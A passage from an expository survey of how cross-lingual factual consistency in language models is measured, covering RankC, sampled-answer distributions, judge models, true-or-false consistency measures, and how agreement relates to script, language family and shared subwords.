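The ranking also leaves out how confident the model is. Suppose the model gives Apple a probability of 0.31 and Microsoft 0.30 in English, and the reverse in Spanish. If the other eight candidates are in the same order in both languages, the question scores 37%. It would also score 37% if the two probabilities were 0.90 and 0.05, although the model is nearly undecided in the first case and contradicts itself in the second.

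Comparing rankings discards the probabilities, but it can keep differences in confidence from looking like disagreements about facts. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is", but only 0.13 after the German equivalent. Comparing these probabilities directly would suggest a large disagreement about the capital of France, though Paris may well rank first in both languages.

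Liu, Qi and colleagues define consistency by comparing whole distributions of answers. Under their definition, a question is translated into a second language, the model answers it in that language, and the answer is translated back. The model is consistent if this gives nearly the same distribution as asking directly, allowing for a difference in how sharply the two distributions are peaked. Measuring the difference exactly would require summing over every answer the model could write, so they use RankC as an approximation. They describe RankC as insensitive to tokenization and to the overall level of the probabilities. They are right about the overall level, because a change that affects all candidates equally doesn't change their order. The claim about tokenization is only partly correct, because the way a tokenizer splits a name can still change its rank.

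### RankC on multiple-choice questions

Recent papers have kept the RankC formula but changed what the model ranks. Liu, Qi and colleagues apply the formula to BMLAMA and to two multiple-choice tests: MMMLU, a translated set of exam-style questions, and XCSQA, which tests common sense. On the multiple-choice tests, the model ranks the answer letters, A to D for MMMLU and A to E for XCSQA.

Shorter lists have higher chance levels, and the limits set by the first choice move too:

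| Candidates | Chance level | Highest score if first choices differ | Lowest score if they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 33% | 88% |
| 4 | 38% | 36% | 85% |
| 5 | 31% | 36% | 82% |
| 10 | 16% | 37% | 79% |

A score of 38% is thus more than double the chance level on a typical BMLAMA question but no better than chance on MMMLU. The next table gives the RankC scores that Liu, Qi and colleagues report for five models before further training, averaged over language pairs that include English. The figures in brackets are rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 100.

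| Model | MMMLU (4 letters) | XCSQA (5 letters) | BMLAMA (about 10 names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.6 (50) | 64.6 (49) | 41.9 (31) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6 (58) | 58.3 (40) | 42.2 (31) |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.1 (62) | 61.9 (45) | 38.9 (27) |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72.2 (55) | 62.6 (46) | 41.9 (31) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 (37) | 60.2 (42) | 40.9 (30) |

Part of the gap between the tests disappears after rescaling, and for Llama 3.1 8B the order of the two multiple-choice tests reverses. The remaining difference is hard to interpret because the tests also differ in subject matter and languages, and because a multiple-choice prompt shows the model all the options before it answers. The BMLAMA scores are also not directly comparable to the 2023 models' averages of 25% to 32%. Those averages cover all pairs of languages, including many pairs of two weaker ones, while the BMLAMA scores here cover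 only pairs with English, which is usually a model's strongest language.

Using letters as the candidate answers can also raise RankC for reasons unrelated to the question, because a model may prefer "A" over "D" in every language. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, by Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports an extreme case. One of the methods they compared, INCLINE, adjusts a model's internal states while it processes a question. They fitted the adjustment on BMLAMA and then tested Aya Expanse 8B on MMMLU. RankC rose by 26.5 points, to about 98%, but accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to about the 25% expected from guessing, as the model began to predict the same letter nearly every time.

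Judged by RankC alone, this result would be the best in the comparison. Qi, Wang and colleagues detected the failure because they also reported accuracy, which is the least one needs to interpret a high score on option letters. Shuffling the options separately in each language and ranking their contents rather than their letters would be a further check, since a habit of choosing one letter would then no longer produce matching answers.

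They also used RankC on questions from the GeoMLAMA test whose right answers depend on the culture. One asks what time of day people normally shower, and the expected answer for China is the evening. On questions whose expected answers differ between English and Chinese, Qwen2.5 7B scored 61%. Two rankings with different first choices cannot score more than 37%, however many candidates there are, so the model must have given the same first choice in both languages on at least 39% of these questions. If each question has a single right answer per language, every such match includes at least one mistake, so a high RankC is a bad sign on this kind of question.

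Each of these uses requires a list of candidate answers and access to the probability the model gives each one. Qi, Wang and colleagues could not calculate RankC on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, because models write their own answers and there is no list to rank.

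## Measuring agreement in free-text answers and true-or-false judgments

Chatbot users see a single free-text answer rather than a ranked list of candidates, and asking again may produce a different answer. *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 was asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. It named Paris Saint-Germain in English and Spanish, but FC Barcelona, which he had already left, in Chinese and Japanese.

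Supplied lists of answers can misrepresent what a model would write on its own. In a multiple-choice test, the options are in the prompt, so the model may recognize an answer that it would not have recalled. BMLAMA avoids this because the model never sees the candidates, but the answer it would have written may not be among them. Suppose a model would write "Pixar" in English and "NeXT" in Spanish when asked where Steve Jobs worked. If it ranks Apple first among the ten candidates in both languages, RankC counts a match even though users would see two different answers.

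Comparing free-text answers requires deciding which ones match. "Germany" and "Deutschland" are the same answer, and so are "Boris Spassky" and the Spanish "Borís Spaski", but it is less clear whether "Catholicism" and "Christianity" should match. Chat models also usually pick each subword partly at random, so a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice in one language. A difference between two languages is only informative if it is larger than this variation within a single language.

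Xing and colleagues compared answers using LaBSE, a model that converts text in many languages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They averaged the similarity of the answers over all pairs of 12 languages. GPT-3.5 scored 0.706, and Llama 2 7B, the best of four open models, scored 0.577. But the correct answers scored only 0.849 when compared with one another in the same way, so even a model that was right in every language would have appeared inconsistent. The score for unrelated answers is also unknown, so it is unclear what score would indicate no agreement. In newer studies, researchers explicitly classify whether two answers match.

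### Comparing distributions of sampled answers

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, from July 2026, treats a model's answer to a question as a distribution. The test covers seven relations, including capital, religion and occupation, in English, German, Spanish, Swedish, Bulgarian and Korean. Its facts come from KLAR, with wrong answers and translation errors corrected. Some questions have several right answers, so that the test can show which one a model is most likely to give in each language.

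Each of the four models answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.8 and ten times at 1.2. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses subwords. Each run used one of five phrasings, chosen at random, and an instruction in the question's language to give exactly one answer. GPT-5.1 then extracted the answer, correct or not, and put it into a standard English form. Each answer's estimated probability was the share of the ten runs that gave it.

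To compare two languages, the paper uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let P and Q be the answer distributions in the two languages, and let M be their average, so that M(x) = (P(x) + Q(x)) / 2 for each answer x. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x))

Both sums run over all the answers, and an answer with zero probability adds nothing to its sum. The distance is the square root of the divergence. With base-2 logarithms, both are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

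Suppose a model is asked for the citizenship of Boris Spassky, the Soviet chess champion who became a French citizen. In ten English runs it answers "Russia" eight times and "France" twice, and in ten Spanish runs it answers "Russia" four times and "France" six times. The average distribution is 0.6 for "Russia" and 0.4 for "France". The English sum is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.4) = 0.132, and the Spanish sum is 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.4) = 0.117. The divergence is half their total, about 0.125, and the distance is its square root, about 0.353.

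The results mean very different things depending on whether the measure includes the square root. The lowest average for any pair of languages is 0.126, for Spanish and Swedish. That corresponds to the shift of four answers in ten in the example if it is a divergence, but only to a little more than a shift from eight answers in ten to seven, which gives 0.098, if it is a distance. The paper gives no formula. It calls the measure a distance, which normally implies the square root, but its numbers don't confirm this. One average is 0.853, which is above the maximum of 0.833 for a distance with natural logarithms, so the logarithms must be to base 2, where the maximum is 1 with or without the root.

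The highest average for a pair of languages was 0.282, for Bulgarian and Korean. Differences between relations were larger:

| Relation | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.405 |
| City of origin | 0.397 |
| Religion | 0.363 |
| Capital | 0.125 |

An average distance of 0.28 can result from very different behaviour. A model could give entirely different answers to 28% of the questions and identical answers to the rest. It could also shift a little on every question, since giving a particular answer five times in ten instead of eight produces a distance of 0.27. Users would notice entirely different answers much more than small shifts.

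Some of the distance must come from chance. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, two separate sets of ten runs in the same language will differ by about 0.15 on average, assuming the distance is calculated with the square root. If it gives one answer nine times in ten, the average is about 0.16. Both are above the Spanish-Swedish average. A model that always gives the same answer to a question adds no noise, so the overall average depends on how many questions get varying answers. If answers varied on half the questions, noise alone would produce an average of about 0.08.

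The paper argues that the pattern is not sampling noise because it appears at both temperatures. This is weak evidence, since noise would also appear at both. A better check would be to compare two sets of runs in the same language and report that distance alongside the others. Noise is less likely to explain why Bulgarian and Korean score more than twice as high as Spanish and Swedish, unless the models' answers vary much more from run to run in Bulgarian and Korean. It could explain more of the gap between occupation and capital, because answers can vary more when a question has many acceptable ones.

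Answer extraction can widen the same gap. GPT-5.1 was instructed to translate each answer without changing its basic meaning, so "Catholicism" in one language and "Christianity" in another would probably count as a disagreement. For occupations, the German answer "Schauspielerin" becomes "actress", which may not match "actor" in English. Capitals, by contrast, rarely have broader or narrower names. According to the paper, some normalizations may be wrong, and checking all of them by hand was not feasible. The paper also reports that one of the four models, gpt-oss-20b, followed instructions poorly and was much weaker in several languages, which may have raised the averages.

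### Asking a model whether two answers agree

Researchers can ask a language model whether two answers mean the same thing, instead of translating every answer into a standard form. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, from June 2026, gives a judge model the question and both answers, with the language of each, and has it decide whether they convey the same core fact. In a separate step, Gemini 2.5 Flash compares each answer with the correct one.

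The paper uses two test sets. CLIKE contains general Wikidata facts as fill-in-the-blank questions in 13 languages. The paper uses 2,000 of its subjects, which gives about 18,000 questions. ECLeKTic contains questions about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of its 12 languages, and asks them in all 12. This tests whether a model can use a fact in languages other than the one in which it probably learned it. For example, a model was asked in Italian where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz studied law. It incorrectly named the University of Buenos Aires when it worked through English, but correctly named the National University of La Plata when it worked through Spanish.

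ECLeKTic scores are accuracies, so they don't measure whether wrong answers match. CLIKE is better suited to measuring consistency, but its languages do not all have the same questions. It has 18,000 questions, whereas 2,000 subjects would give 26,000 if all 13 languages covered every subject. The standard errors in the paper's results imply roughly 1,800 questions in English and 450 in Bulgarian. This uneven coverage may explain why accuracy with ordinary prompting was slightly higher in Bulgarian (68.2%) than in English (66.5%), since facts with Bulgarian names are probably better known.

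The researchers tested ways of prompting a model to search its memory in other languages. In one, the model chooses a language, works out the answer in it and translates the result back. In another, it works out an answer separately in each of a fixed set of languages and takes the most common one. Both made the model more accurate, which raises agreement by itself. The researchers therefore grouped every pair of answers by whether both, one or neither was correct, and checked whether the new prompts increased agreement within these groups.

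The following invented figures show the calculation:

| Correct answers in the pair | Agreement with ordinary prompting | Share of pairs, ordinary prompting | Share of pairs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 95% | 40% | 60% |
| One | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Neither | 35% | 30% | 20% |

Ordinary prompting gives an overall agreement of 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 30% + 0.35 × 30%, or 50%. If the new method changed only accuracy, the groups' shares would change but the rate of agreement within each group would not. The expected agreement would then be 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 20% + 0.35 × 20%, or 65%. If the observed agreement is 70%, accuracy explains all but five points of the 20-point increase.

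The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test checks whether chance could produce such an excess. For each group s, it takes the number of agreeing pairs under the new method, aₛ, and subtracts the number expected if the method made no difference within the group, Eₛ. It then combines the three groups:

χ² = (Σ (aₛ − Eₛ))² / Σ Vₛ

Vₛ is the variance of aₛ expected by chance. A large χ² means the method and agreement are related even among pairs with the same number of correct answers.

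The test doesn't give the size of the effect, so the researchers also fitted a logistic regression. Here p is the probability that two answers agree, and each term in square brackets is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁[one correct] + β₂[both correct] + β₃[new method]

The coefficient β₃ measures the effect of the method with the number of correct answers held constant. The paper reports these results:

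| Comparison | Agreement before | Expected from accuracy | Observed | Excess in points | β₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting → several languages and a vote | 49.8% | 68.1% | 74.1% | 6.0 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary prompting → a language the model chooses | 49.8% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 4.3 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary prompting → reasoning in the question's language | 49.8% | 56.8% | 58.5% | 1.7 | 0.23 |
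| Reasoning in the question's language → several languages and a vote | 58.5% | 69.6% | 74.1% | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning in the question's language → a language the model chooses | 58.5% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 2.9 | 0.43 |

Higher accuracy alone would produce about three quarters of the largest gain, 18.3 of 24.3 points. The remaining 6.0 points are still a considerable effect. A coefficient of 0.89 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.4, which would raise a group's agreement from 35% to 57%.

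The excess does not mean that the model's knowledge became more unified. Most of it probably comes from pairs in which both answers are wrong, because pairs with two correct answers already agree almost always and pairs with one correct answer should almost never agree. The paper gives no rates for the separate groups. The voting method also produces some of the agreement, because the model works through the same set of languages and takes a vote whether the question is in Spanish or Japanese. It is therefore likely to reach the same answer, right or wrong.

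Every comparison has a p-value below 0.001 in both tests, but these values are probably too small. A fact with names in all 13 languages yields 78 pairs of answers, and a single mistake in one language affects 12 of them, yet the regression treats the pairs as independent. Resampling whole facts instead of pairs would give a more reliable margin of error. An excess of six points would probably still be significant, but the 1.7 points for reasoning in the question's language are less certain.

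Judging errors can also weaken the control for accuracy. If the judge rejects a correct answer because of an unfamiliar spelling, a pair of matching correct answers is counted among the pairs with only one correct answer. A more accurate method produces more of these misclassified pairs, which raises agreement in that group and looks like an improvement in consistency. The researchers checked 100 random examples by hand and found that the judge had classified all of them correctly. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and higher in languages that the sample barely covered.

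### The one-directional measure for true-or-false claims

When a model judges statements as true or false, its answers can be compared across languages without matching names. But a symmetric agreement score is harder to interpret, because two wrong judgments of the same claim are always identical, unlike two wrong answers to an open question, which may differ. A model that misjudges every claim in both languages would score 100% agreement.

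*Fair Fact-Checking*, from September 2026, avoids rewarding such a model by starting from the claims it judges correctly in English:

one-directional consistency = claims judged correctly in both languages / claims judged correctly in English

The paper tested eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages, and scored the models on half of the claims. All the claims in the paper's list come from 18 BMLAMA templates, and nearly three quarters concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages, although the paper describes them as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts.

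Of the claims they judged correctly in English, the models also judged 84.3% correctly in another language, on average. Random guessing would already score 50%. If success in English had no bearing on success in other languages, the score would equal the model's accuracy in those languages, which averaged 72.7%. Mistral 7B had the lowest score, 71.5%, about 7 points above its accuracy of 64.9%. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest, 90.3%, about 13 points above its accuracy of 77.0%.

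Unlike COverlap, the measure ignores claims that a model gets right only in the other language. Suppose a model judges 600 of 1,000 claims correctly in English and 800 in Polish, including all 600. Its score from English to Polish is 100%, although its verdicts differ on 200 claims. The score from Polish to English would be 75%, so reporting both directions would reveal the difference. Starting only from English also doesn't measure whether the model's verdicts in the other languages agree with one another.

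The measure also doesn't protect against a model that always gives the same verdict. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, a model that always answers "false" is right about the same half in every language, so it scores 100%. *Fair Fact-Checking* prevents this by replacing the model's own threshold for calling a claim true. It subtracts the model's score for the word "FALSE" from its score for "TRUE" and uses the median difference in each language as the threshold, so about half of the claims count as true. This tests whether the model can tell true claims from false ones, but the resulting verdicts may differ from those a user would see.

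### Altered Wikidata facts

Some models favor one verdict strongly enough to reverse a comparison between languages. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata with names in eight languages and made four false versions of each by replacing either the subject or the object with an entity drawn either at random or from those with the same property. For example, replacing France with Italy turns a fact about the French capital into "The capital of Italy is Paris". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all 20,000 statements, and five models judged them.

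The table shows three of the models. The false statements are those with a new subject that has the same property. The last column is the average of the two before it, and a model that always gave the same verdict would score 50% there.

| Model | Language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | German | 85% | 56% | 71% |
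| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | 88% | 29% | 59% |
| Qwen3 14B | English | 58% | 69% | 63% |
| Qwen3 14B | Korean | 22% | 75% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Korean | 67% | 85% | 76% |

Llama accepts most Korean statements, true or false, so it appears to do better in Korean than in English when scored on true statements alone. Qwen3 14B accepts few Korean statements of either kind. Its average is below 50% because Park and colleagues counted unclear verdicts as wrong. They also calculated COverlap for each pair of languages. On false statements, Qwen3's correct answers overlapped about as much between Western and Asian languages as within each group, which they attribute to its tendency to answer "false".

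Llama's result in Korean may not apply to models that support the language, because Llama's developers do not list Korean as supported. But Park and colleagues found a smaller drop of the same kind in Mistral Nemo. They also found that models were often better at rejecting plausible false statements than random ones. In 59 of 80 comparisons, accuracy was at least as high when the replacement had the same property as when it was random. They suggest that random combinations are unlike anything in the training data and make the models' judgments unstable.

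Some labels may be wrong. Park and colleagues treated an altered statement as false if Wikidata did not contain it, but Wikidata is incomplete and may, for example, omit a person's second occupation. A model that correctly accepted such a statement would lose a point. Gemini also had an advantage because it was used to write the statements and may judge its own wording more easily. The researchers could check the sentences closely only in English and Korean, and to some extent in French and Japanese. They could not check the other four languages, so awkward wording may explain some of the differences there.

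A fault in processing the prompt before it reaches the model can produce agreement between languages as well as disagreement. While preparing its tests, *Fair Fact-Checking* found that one model had been loaded with a tokenizer that silently deleted all non-Latin text. The model's Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompts were therefore empty and identical, so its verdicts in those languages would all have matched. The researchers then converted every prompt into subwords and back, and ran a model only if this reproduced the original text exactly.

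## Which language pairs agree: correlations with script, family and shared vocabulary

Some pairs of languages agree much more than others. In the three models that Qi and colleagues tested in 2023, English, French, Spanish and Catalan agreed relatively often, and so did Dutch in the two models that had learned it. Vietnamese and Turkish also agreed well with these languages in all three models. Common descent could explain the agreement among the first five, which are all Indo-European, but not their agreement with Vietnamese and Turkish, which are unrelated to them. All seven languages use the Latin alphabet. Russian and Ukrainian, another pair with high agreement, share both an alphabet and a recent ancestor.

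To find out which kind of similarity matters most, Qi and colleagues compared each language pair's RankC score with five measures of how similar the two languages are.

### Five measures of similarity

Four of the measures come from lang2vec, a software library that scores pairs of languages from 0 to 1 using databases of the world's languages. Syntactic similarity compares the languages' grammar, and phonological similarity compares their sounds. Geographic similarity depends on where the languages are spoken, so German and Polish, which are neighbours, score 1. Genetic similarity depends on how far apart two languages are in the family tree of Glottolog, a catalogue of languages. German and Polish score 0.14 because they belong to different branches of Indo-European, while Russian and Ukrainian score 0.8.

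Some of these factors plausibly affect how often two languages agree. A model might process two languages with similar grammar in similar ways, and texts from neighbouring regions probably mention many of the same people and places.

The fifth measure is subword vocabulary overlap. The researchers take a text that exists in both languages, split both versions with the model's own tokenizer and list the different subwords in each. If V(l) is the list for language l, the overlap is:

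overlap(l, l′) = |V(l) ∩ V(l′)| / |V(l) ∪ V(l′)|

The top line counts the subwords on both lists, and the bottom line counts those on at least one.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "The capital of France is Paris" into its six words, and the French "La capitale de la France est Paris" into "La", "capital", "e", "de", "la", "France", "est" and "Paris". The two sentences share three of their 11 distinct subwords ("capital", "France" and "Paris"), so the overlap is 3/11, or 27%. The Vietnamese "Thủ đô của Pháp là Paris", split into six words, shares only "Paris" with the English sentence, an overlap of 1/11, or 9%. A Greek translation would share no subwords with the English sentence.

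Qi and colleagues calculated the overlap on BMLAMA, the set of questions on which they measured consistency, and on Flores-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences that people translated from English into 200 languages for testing machine translation. The overlap between two languages differs from model to model because each model has its own tokenizer.

### What the 2023 analysis found

Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line:

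r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the similarity of language pair i, yᵢ is its RankC score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all pairs. The coefficient is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in RankC that the best-fit line accounts for. The 17 languages of BMLAMA-17 form 136 pairs, and the 53 of BMLAMA-53 form 1,378.

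| Languages | Model | Syntactic | Genetic | Geographic | Phonological | Overlap in BMLAMA | Overlap in Flores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | mT5-large | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 17 | XLM-RoBERTa-large | −0.04 | 0.42 | 0.34 | −0.09 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 53 | BLOOM-3b | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 53 | mT5-large | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
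| 53 | XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Vocabulary overlap has the highest correlation in every row. For XLM-RoBERTa-large on 53 languages, overlap in Flores accounts for about 40% of the variation in RankC, and genetic similarity for about 8%. Similar grammar makes little difference, and similar sounds make none. Qi and colleagues concluded that facts may pass between languages mainly through shared subwords rather than through a deeper, language-independent representation.

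For BLOOM-3b, the correlation with vocabulary overlap in Flores is weaker across the 17 languages, at 0.49. BLOOM does not support ten of those languages. When Qi and colleagues kept only the supported languages, the correlation rose to 0.79 for Flores and 0.83 for BMLAMA, which they took as confirmation. But that leaves seven languages and 21 pairs. Ten of the pairs consist of two languages in Latin script (Catalan, English, French, Spanish or Vietnamese), and the other 11 include Arabic or Chinese. A general difference between these two groups could produce most of the correlation. BMLAMA-53 has more supported languages, so its correlations for them, 0.75 for Flores and 0.76 for BMLAMA, are harder to dismiss.

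Two models with about seven billion parameters gave similar results on the 17 languages. The correlations with overlap in BMLAMA and Flores were 0.60 and 0.52 for LLaMA-7b, and 0.69 and 0.48 for BLOOM-7.1b.

### What high overlap can mean

Two languages can have high subword overlap without having many words in common. In mT5-large, Qi and colleagues found high overlap and high consistency for close relatives such as Swedish and Danish, or Indonesian and Malay. Their examples for BLOOM-3b include Serbian and Ukrainian, Belarusian and Ukrainian, and Bulgarian and Serbian, but BLOOM supports none of these languages. Its tokenizer probably has few subwords for Cyrillic text and splits most words into letters and short fragments. Every language in that script shares these pieces, which would explain the high overlap.

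The pair with the highest consistency in BLOOM-3b is Russian and Ukrainian, neither of which BLOOM supports. The model is right 22.1% of the time in Russian and 22.7% in Ukrainian, so it can be right in both on at most 22.1% of the questions. English and Spanish, with a RankC of 52%, probably share a first choice on more than half of the questions. If Russian and Ukrainian match at least as often, most of their matches are shared mistakes. Vocabulary overlap may therefore predict that a model makes the same guesses in two languages, as well as that it knows the same facts.

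Models don't always give the same answer in Russian and Ukrainian. When asked where David Cameron, the former British prime minister, worked, BLOOM-3b gave the correct answer, London, in Russian but answered Moscow in Ukrainian. The two languages have a subword overlap of 0.76 in general, but only 0.17 for this question. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the fact in Russian but could not transfer it to Ukrainian because the two versions of the question shared so few subwords.

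One example is weak evidence for this, and the two overlap figures are not comparable. Short sentences almost always overlap less than long texts, because a long text uses most of the common subwords and a short sentence uses only a few. An overlap of 0.17 is remarkable only if other Russian and Ukrainian questions overlap more. A better test would compare the questions on which the two languages agree with those on which they disagree. Script, family and the amount of training data would be the same for both sets, so they could not explain a difference in overlap.

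### Newer models

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, repeated the analysis with four newer open models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B. They again calculated overlap on Flores, but considered only pairs that include English. The correlation averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models. Hebrew, which shares almost no subwords with English, was near the bottom in most models, and languages such as Indonesian were higher on both measures.

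The average is close to the 2023 results, so the pattern is not limited to older models. However, the appendix lists 12 languages, and if the analysis used these, English appears in only 11 pairs. With 11 pairs, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.91, so the differences between the four models could be due to chance.

It is also unclear which measure the researchers correlated with overlap. The main text gives it as the consistency measure of Qi and colleagues, but the appendix gives it as cross-lingual accuracy. If it was accuracy, the result shows that models answer more accurately in languages that share more subwords with English. Such languages also tend to have more training data.

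The appendix gives separate results for each source language, meaning the language from which knowledge is supposed to transfer. Overlap accounts for 99.5% of the variation for French, 80% for Italian, 69% for Spanish, 33% for English, and less than 1% for Japanese and Chinese. It accounts for only 24% for Portuguese, although Portuguese vocabulary is very similar to Spanish. Such differences suggest that the separate figures are unstable. The results for Japanese and Chinese are still informative, because these languages share many written characters and so should overlap more with each other than with most of the other languages. If overlap had a strong effect of its own, it should account for some of the variation in at least one of them.

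Similarity between languages can also matter when the prompt contains the facts the model needs. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B two documents and a question that required combining them. They varied the languages of the question and the documents among English, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Performance correlated strongly with the similarity between the question's language and that of the document containing the answer, at 0.66 to 0.89 depending on the question's language. For the other document, which only connected the question to the answer, the correlations were 0.01 to 0.20.

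These figures are imprecise because they cover only five languages, but they suggest that similarity between languages helps a model even when it is given the fact. If so, part of the earlier correlations in memory tests may come from how the model reads the question or writes the answer, rather than how it stores facts. Meng and colleagues scored answers by the words they shared with the expected answer, so a name spelled the same in both languages would also have been easier to get right.

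### Changing only the subject's name

*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* translates only the name of the subject, whereas an ordinary comparison translates the whole question and the names of the possible answers. The paper starts with an English sentence such as "Paris is the capital of __", replaces "Paris" with its name in Arabic, Tamil or one of 50 other languages, and leaves the rest in English. The model should give the same answer to both versions.

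This removes several sources of disagreement, including badly translated templates and the need to produce the answer's name in another language. The paper also drops the list of candidates and uses RankC to compare the model's five most likely answers from its full vocabulary. With so many possible answers, two unrelated top-five lists would normally have nothing in common.

Two lists can still match because of the English wording. The phrase "is the capital of" makes countries likely answers whatever city comes before it. The paper therefore includes a baseline with no subject, "__ is the capital of __", and compares its answers with those for the original sentence. Only agreement above this baseline indicates that the model used the foreign name.

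The models include XLM-RoBERTa, mT5, mT0 (a version of mT5 trained further to follow instructions) and Llama 3. The paper groups the 52 languages separately by script (Latin or other), family (Indo-European or other) and region (Europe or other). Agreement was higher for names from languages in Latin script, from Indo-European languages and from languages of Europe. Script made the largest difference in XLM-RoBERTa and Llama 3. All three differences were smaller in the encoder-decoder models, mT5 and mT0. Smaller tests with sentences in French, Vietnamese and Armenian gave similar results, so the pattern does not depend on English.

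Results for four languages suggest why script might matter. Agreement was clearly above the baseline in most cases with German and Indonesian names, but often close to it with Arabic and Tamil names, as if the sentence had no subject. The simplest explanation is that the model did not recognize the Arabic and Tamil names. It may know that Paris is the capital of France but fail to connect the Tamil name for Paris with that fact.

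Identical spellings of names raise the measured agreement between languages in Latin script, whether or not the model recalls the same facts in both. Paris is also "Paris" in German, so replacing the English name with the German one leaves the sentence unchanged and guarantees perfect agreement. This happens often between languages in Latin script and almost never between English and Arabic. Reporting results separately for names with different spellings would show how much of the script effect remains.

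### Script, family and vocabulary go together

English and Spanish share a script, a distant ancestor, a region and many subwords, while English and Japanese share hardly any of these. If most language pairs resemble one of these two examples, any of these factors could explain which pairs agree.

Partial correlation is one way to separate two explanations. It measures how closely RankC follows genetic similarity once overlap is held constant:

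partial r = (r_RG − r_RO × r_GO) / √((1 − r_RO²) × (1 − r_GO²))

Qi and colleagues report the correlations of RankC with genetic similarity (r_RG) and with overlap (r_RO), but not the correlation between genetic similarity and overlap (r_GO). If family had no effect of its own, the partial correlation between RankC and genetic similarity, controlling for overlap, would be zero. This happens when r_GO equals r_RG / r_RO. For XLM-RoBERTa-large on 17 languages, using overlap in Flores, that ratio is 0.42 / 0.79, or 0.53. For mT5-large it is 0.74, and on the 53 languages it is between 0.44 and 0.66.

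Correlations of this size are plausible because related languages tend to have similar words. Family might therefore matter only because relatives share vocabulary. On these figures, genetic similarity cannot account for the whole effect of overlap, because r_GO would have to be greater than 1.

But this comparison may understate the correlation with family. Vocabulary overlap is an exact count made with the model's own tokenizer, while lang2vec's scores are rough estimates, and errors in a measure usually weaken its correlations. Qi and colleagues suspect that poor data on smaller languages explains why the genetic and geographic correlations are mostly lower for 53 languages than for 17.

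Their analysis also has no measure of script, which is a more serious gap. Two languages with different scripts share few subwords beyond numbers, punctuation and the odd foreign name. Overlap is therefore partly a measure of whether the scripts match. Of the 136 pairs in BMLAMA-17, 30 share a script: 28 pairs in Latin script, Russian and Ukrainian in Cyrillic, and Arabic and Persian in Arabic script. (This counts Japanese and Chinese as different.) The following invented figures show what could happen:

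| Pairs | Number | Average overlap | Average RankC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same script | 30 | 0.30 | 45% |
| Different scripts | 106 | 0.05 | 28% |

If overlap and RankC were unrelated within each group, with standard deviations of 0.05 for overlap and 5 percentage points for RankC, the correlation over all 136 pairs would still be 0.73, as high as the published ones. But among languages with the same script, sharing more subwords would make no difference to RankC. Calculating the correlation separately for the Latin-script pairs would show whether it does.

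The effects of script and family are easier to separate with languages that share only one of the two with most other languages in a study. Turkish uses the Latin alphabet but is not Indo-European, and Greek is Indo-European but has its own alphabet. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* included both in its study of OLMo 7B, a model trained mainly on English text. Recall in Greek stopped improving early in training, while recall in Turkish continued to improve along with French, Spanish and Catalan. At the end of training, COverlap was generally higher for pairs of languages with the same script. The paper concludes that script matters more than family.

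### Names with the same spelling

The advantage of Latin script might come entirely from shared names. A model that has learned from English text that Paris is the capital of France needs to learn little more to answer in French, because both names are spelled the same. Identical names can also raise RankC directly, because a model that ranks candidates only by how familiar their names are would probably produce much the same order in both languages.

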